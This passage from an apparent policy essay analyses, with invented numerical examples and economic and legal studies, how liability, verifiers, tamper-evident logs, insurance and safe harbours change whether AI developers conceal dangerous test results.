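The law treats forecasts differently from claims about what a company has observed. Investors could test a claim about current models against the company's records, including some that METR saw. A claim about future models is harder to prove false, but investors could still ask whether Anthropic believed it and whether the filing left out facts that weighed against it. Federal law protects many forecasts that public companies make with proper warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

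Investors would be able to challenge Anthropic's statement in a lawsuit, which readers of a risk report normally can't do. The court could order the company to hand over internal test results, including material it had redacted from a published review. None of this suggests that the statement was false.

Securities law also applies to private share sales, but investors in those sales usually have to rely on the anti-fraud rule and prove that the company lied deliberately or recklessly. In either case, the law protects people who buy shares and mainly compensates them for money they lose on those shares. A hidden danger that threatened the public but was unlikely to affect the company's value might not count as material. Someone injured by the model who owned no shares would have to sue under a different law.

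## How does liability for concealed risks change which arrangement works best?

People injured by an AI model can sue its developer, but the threat of a lawsuit discourages hiding a bad test result only if the developer expects to lose and has the money to pay. The example below uses invented figures to show how much depends on those two conditions.

### The gain from hiding a result

Suppose a developer's private test shows that its new model has a dangerous fault. If the developer reveals the result, it has to fix the fault before release, which removes the danger but costs $200 million in lost profit. If it hides the result, it keeps the $200 million, but there is a 1% chance that the fault will cause $50 billion of harm. The victims would then have a 60% chance of proving that the developer concealed the danger, and they would win damages only if they proved it. The developer's expected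 liability is:

1% × $50 billion × 60% = $300 million

This is more than $200 million, so the developer reveals the result.

If the developer could pay no more than $20 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability would fall to $120 million. It would then gain $80 million by hiding the result, while exposing other people to $500 million of expected harm. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Weil points out that raising an award above a company's value adds no deterrence.

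Even a very rich developer couldn't pay the full damages for a large enough disaster. If the fault instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm would still be $500 million, but a developer that could pay at most $50 billion would have an expected liability of only $3 million. Losses on that scale are possible. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

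Whether the developer hides the result also depends on its own estimate of the danger. If its managers thought the chance of a $50 billion disaster was 0.5% rather than 1%, they would expect to pay $150 million and would hide the result. The example leaves out the managers' consciences, the developer's reputation and the possibility that an employee will speak up, all of which make concealment less attractive.

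### What a verifier, a log and a promise add

Suppose a verifier has a 50% chance of discovering the hidden result before release. If it does, the developer has to fix the fault and pay a penalty. For the developer that can pay only $20 billion, hiding the result is now worth:

0.5 × ($200 million − $120 million) − 0.5 × penalty

With liability, the developer does better by revealing the result if the penalty exceeds $80 million, compared with $200 million if there is no liability. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to have this effect unless the verifier catches about 99% of concealed results.

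A tamper-evident log and a public promise can both help victims prove their case. Victims must show that the developer had the bad result and that withholding it was wrong. Suppose their chances of proving these points are 75% and 80%, which multiply to the original 60%. The log might raise the first to 95%, because a dated entry shows that the test took place. A promise to publish every result from a named set of tests might raise the second to 90%, because leaving one out would make the developer's report false.

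| What victims can use | Chance of proving concealment | Expected liability if the developer can pay $20 billion | Penalty needed with a verifier that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | $120 million | $80 million |
| A log | 76% | $152 million | $48 million |
| A promise | 67.5% | $135 million | $65 million |
| Both | 85.5% | $171 million | $29 million |

A log and a promise greatly reduce the penalty the verifier needs, but they can't replace the verifier here. Even if victims were certain to prove concealment, the developer's expected liability would be $200 million, the same amount it gains by hiding the result.

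A developer that can pay the full $50 billion reveals the result as long as it thinks victims have more than a 40% chance of proving their case. If it thought they had only a 30% chance, it would expect to pay $150 million and would hide the result. A log that raised the chance to 60% would lead it to reveal the result, even without a verifier.

### Why liability can discourage testing

Now suppose the developer hasn't run the test, and there is a 10% chance that its model has the fault. If the law punishes only the concealment of known risks, the developer can avoid liability by not finding out. Testing would cost it $20 million on average (a 10% chance of giving up $200 million), plus the price of the test. Not testing would cost it nothing but would expose other people to $50 million of expected harm.

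*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) gives a similar example, citing research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Important safety problems persisted even though the formal procedures looked sound.

Requiring disclosure can also discourage testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite found. But Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who can keep quiet about what they find have too much incentive to investigate what they are selling, because some of what they learn has no value to society and only helps them get a better price. He therefore favoured making sellers disclose, although he thought buyers might need the freedom to stay silent.

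*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reaches a less definite conclusion about dangerous products. In its model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. This cost differs between firms, and unravelling doesn't occur because customers can't tell whether a silent firm has tested.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their result. Suppose a product's expected harm is equally likely to be 0 or 8, and a firm's profit is (10 − h)² ÷ 4, where h is the harm that customers expect. If firms must disclose what they know, customers assume that a silent firm hasn't tested and expect a harm of 4. If disclosure is voluntary and 40% of firms test, the silent firms include those with bad results, so customers expect a harm of 5 from them.

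| The firm's profit | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| After a good result | 25 | 25 |
| After a bad result | 1 | 6.25, by staying silent |
| Average if it tests | 13 | 15.6 |
| If it doesn't test | 9 | 6.25 |
| Most it would pay for a test | 4 | 9.4 |

Under the voluntary rule, customers' suspicion of silent firms encourages testing, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's paradox. Here the chance to hide a bad result also encourages it. Customers therefore learn of more good results than under mandatory disclosure, but not of the bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better for society, but found no simple way to tell when each one is.

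Another weakness of mandatory disclosure in their model is that firms usually test too little. With a straight-line demand curve, like the one behind the profits in the table, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Polinsky and Shavell also point to gaps in rules that require particular tests. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

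Their conclusions depend on the kind of liability. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless in making the product. Careful firms don't pay, so customers still bear the risk, and the choice between the two disclosure rules matters as much as it did without liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, even if it was careful. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Firms still have a reason to test, because they can use the result to estimate what they will pay.

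Strict liability therefore looks attractive for AI, since victims wouldn't have to prove what the developer knew. In the first example, a developer that could pay in full would expect to pay $500 million if it released the faulty model, so it would have good reason to look for the fault. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that the victims are the firm's customers and that the firm compensates them fully. An AI catastrophe could injure millions of people who never used the model, and the developer might be unable to pay most of them.

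Developers also differ from the firms in the model in that they often suspect what a test will show before they run it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* examines sellers who know more than buyers from the start. In that case, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome, and voluntary disclosure is better under some conditions.

### When a test result becomes evidence

A developer may also avoid research because the written results could help people sue it. In a well-known recent dispute of this kind, plaintiffs allege in a US court filing that Meta found causal evidence that its social media products harmed users' mental health and then buried it (The National, *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, 2025). Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, but according to the filing, a staff member privately insisted that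 the conclusions were valid.

Publicity may have made Meta less willing to study mental health harms to its users. Hughes and Swift (2026) report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers in September 2021, during an outcry over leaked documents, whether the company should stop this research. His question alone doesn't show that Meta stopped.

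Two former Meta researchers told the US Senate that lawyers shaped the company's research. Sattizahn (2025) wrote that lawyers reviewed work on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage from design to the sharing of results. Meta denies that its lawyers could approve or reject projects, and says they never edit results. Savage (2025) wrote that the legal team prevented original research into harm to children who use Meta's virtual reality headsets, so Savage turned to public app reviews instead. If both accounts are accurate, a rule that punished Meta only for hiding results would not have covered research that the company never allowed.

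Lawsuits can also make revealing a bad test result more expensive than hiding it. Suppose the developer in the first example has an older model on the market with the same fault, and admitting the fault would lead to $150 million in lawsuits over the older model. Revealing the result would then cost $350 million, while hiding it would still have an expected cost of $300 million. The developer would hide the result even though it could pay for the whole disaster.

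Kierans and colleagues think written records do more good than harm. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages its risks can greatly reduce its liability. Records could plausibly help or hurt a company, depending on whether it acted on its bad results. A company that doesn't yet know how it will respond to bad results therefore has reason to be wary of recording them.

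### Higher damages and less disclosure

Raising damages for concealment can reduce disclosure when the victims are investors. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, added damages to his model of sellers who may or may not have private news. If a seller hides bad news and a court later discovers it, the seller has to repay some of what the buyer overpaid. Buyers know this, so they will pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more profitable and leads sellers to hide more.

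Liability can lead a developer to hide many more bad results. In the earlier version of the model, with results spread evenly between 0 and 1, a developer hid the worst 24% of results when outsiders were 90% sure that it had a result. That share rises to 30% if investors can recover half of what they overpaid, and to 42% if they can recover 90%.

*Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) argues that this paradox often disappears over time. In their model, managers receive private news at random moments between two compulsory reports. They can publish only the better news or publish everything. While a selective company stays silent, its market value falls because investors increasingly suspect that it is hiding something. If investors recognise that a company publishes everything, silence doesn't reduce its value.

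Higher damages have two opposing effects in this model. Managers who disclose selectively hide more, as Dye found, but they also switch sooner to publishing everything. The first effect is usually larger when damages are low. Above a critical level, the second is larger, and at still higher levels managers publish everything from the start. Depending on how managers are paid, every increase in damages may lead to more disclosure. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also find that managers switch sooner if courts dismiss claims over small losses.

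In the model, high damages lead some honest companies to pay settlements for concealing news they never had, because they can't prove they had none. A complete log would protect an AI developer in that position.

Both models describe investors, who can pay more for a company's shares when they expect compensation. Someone injured by an AI model hasn't bought anything from the developer whose price depends on damages. Dye's paradox is therefore a reason for caution about shareholder lawsuits, but a weak argument against compensating accident victims.

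### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Hospitals offer some evidence of what happens when an organisation discloses its mistakes to the people who could sue over them. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) compares the health system's records from before and after the change, between 1995 and 2007.

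| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The average monthly rate of total liability costs also fell, by 59%. The study can't show that disclosure caused these changes, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The health system also owned its insurer and often accepted legal responsibility for its staff, which made it easier to offer money quickly.

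Later results from Massachusetts were less dramatic. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, found that similar programmes improved the trends in new claims and legal defence costs at some hospitals without worsening liability at any. Unlike earlier studies, theirs compared four hospitals with matched hospitals that had no such programme. But LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*, reported three serious flaws in that study's statistics. The safest conclusion is that admitting errors didn't produce the surge in lawsuits that hospitals feared.

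One reason may be that most of the events were legally minor. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs*, found that 91% of the events in the programmes didn't qualify for compensation, only 5% led to claims or lawsuits, and the median payment was $75,000. A hospital can afford many such payments and knows which patient to approach. An AI developer that admits a dangerous fault may owe much more, or may have no victims yet to compensate.

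### Changing what developers are liable for

Courts could hold developers liable for risks that a reasonable test would have found, whether or not anyone ran it. In the example of the untested model, suppose victims have the same 60% chance of winning. A developer that can pay $50 billion now expects to pay $30 million if it doesn't test, and $20 million plus the cost of the test if it does. It will therefore run any test that costs less than $10 million. A developer that can pay only $20 billion expects to pay $12 million if it doesn't test, so it still won't test.

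Judges would have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run. After a disaster, the test that would have caught the fault may look more obvious than it did before. Voluntary standards could help, and Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can already use them to judge whether a company was negligent. A developer could be found negligent even if its rivals didn't run the test either. In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner responsible for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't have one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

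If a developer skips a test listed in its public safety framework, victims can use the framework to show that the test was reasonable. But this gives developers another reason to promise less.

Another remedy is to protect developers from suffering for candid reports. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have tried a simple version of this in medicine, with laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi studied eight years of claims against most of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws made little difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery, but for the others they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

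The likely explanation is that some patients learned of a mistake only because the doctor apologised. They couldn't use the apology in court, but they could look for other evidence. A law that kept an AI developer's risk report out of court would have the same limit, since victims who had read the report would know which test records to demand. Michigan's programme went further by offering compensation along with the disclosure.

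Protection would work better if it reduced what a developer owed after coming forward early. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski consider damages that grow the longer a company stays silent. In the example with the older model on the market, cutting the $150 million in lawsuits to $50 million would lower the cost of revealing the result to $250 million, below the $300 million expected cost of hiding it, so the developer would reveal it. But people harmed by the older model would receive less unless a public fund or an insurer made up the difference.

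### Can insurers do the checking?

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers act as verifiers. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, but wouldn't have to judge any models. An insurer could hire the same specialists as any other verifier, and it would lose money if they were wrong. It could also make cover conditional on the developer fixing a problem, and review the premium when the developer began a major training run.

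In the first example, insurance could solve the problem of the developer that can pay only $20 billion. If it had to buy $50 billion of cover, an insurer that found the hidden result would want at least $300 million more to cover the fault, so the developer would rather spend $200 million fixing it. But if the insurer didn't find the result, the developer would pay the ordinary premium, keep its $200 million and leave the insurer to pay for any disaster. Insurance without good inspection would then make concealment more attractive than it would be with no insurance.

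An insurer could refuse to pay if the developer had hidden the risk, but then victims would lose the money the insurance was supposed to provide. Weil wants developers to bear part of every loss, and wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Insurers would still need access to the developer's private results, and a log would help them check that they had seen everything.

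According to Weil, supporters of licensed private verifiers cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American company whose mark appears on billions of products, as proof that a private certifier can stay honest. He replies that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and that they wanted an honest assessment of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. In his view, UL earned its authority while it answered to those insurers.

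Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which looks like the arrangement Weil objects to. He argues that it still works because the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they insist on a trustworthy mark. AI is different, since a rogue model might attack a company that has never dealt with its developer. UL's history gives some support to both arrangements, since insurers helped to create it but it stayed trusted after manufacturers began to pay. Weil's better example may be the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys.

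Insurers have little data on AI disasters, but they insured satellite launches before there was any record of losses and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a risk is unclear, which would give developers a reason to be open. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, though such policies cover far smaller losses than those that worry safety researchers.

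No insurer could pay for the largest disasters, so insurers have little reason to include them in premiums, as Weil accepts. He suggests making all leading developers share the cost, much as American nuclear operators have to contribute after an accident at any reactor. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses. If the fault in the first example also had a 10% chance of causing a near miss, and victims could then prove concealment 60% of the time, an award of just over $1.3 billion would be enough to make the $20 billion developer reveal its result. The developer could afford to pay that amount.

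### The risk of a safe harbour

Some certification schemes would reward developers with a safe harbour from lawsuits. Kierans and colleagues see a precedent in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. They argue that similar limits could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards and document their work. They acknowledge that the harm from an accident could still exceed the limit on liability.

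Protecting certified developers from lawsuits can remove the incentive that made them honest. Suppose a developer can pay $50 billion, so that liability alone would make it reveal the bad result. Suppose also that it receives complete protection from lawsuits if a verifier certifies its model, and that the verifier still misses half of all hidden results. Hiding the result is then worth 0.5 × $200 million minus half the penalty, so the developer will hide it unless the penalty is above $200 million. Weil similarly objects that a liability shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the shield.

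A better safe harbour would protect a developer only if it gave the verifier every relevant result. Careful developers would know that an honest mistake wouldn't ruin them, while the penalty for concealment would stay the same. Courts would need a reliable way to distinguish mistakes from concealment, which a log can provide. The developer would also have to agree in advance on which tests to run, or it could qualify by testing very little.

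The table applies the example to the choice of arrangement. A developer with a complete safe harbour belongs in the last row, however much money it has.

| Liability for concealed risks | What works best | What deters concealment in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: the developer can pay the full $50 billion | A log, with a promise to publish every result from named tests | A chance of proof above 40%, even without a verifier | The developer may avoid testing unless it is also liable for what a test should have found |
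| Capped: the developer can pay only $20 billion | A verifier, supported by a log and a promise | A penalty above $80 million if the verifier catches half of hidden results, or above $29 million with a log and a promise | Current American fines are mostly too small, and the verifier needs access to every result |
| Absent: victims can't recover anything | A verifier with a legal right of access and the power to delay a release | A penalty above $200 million if the verifier catches half of hidden results | A log and a promise threaten only the developer's reputation, so almost everything depends on the verifier's skill and independence |
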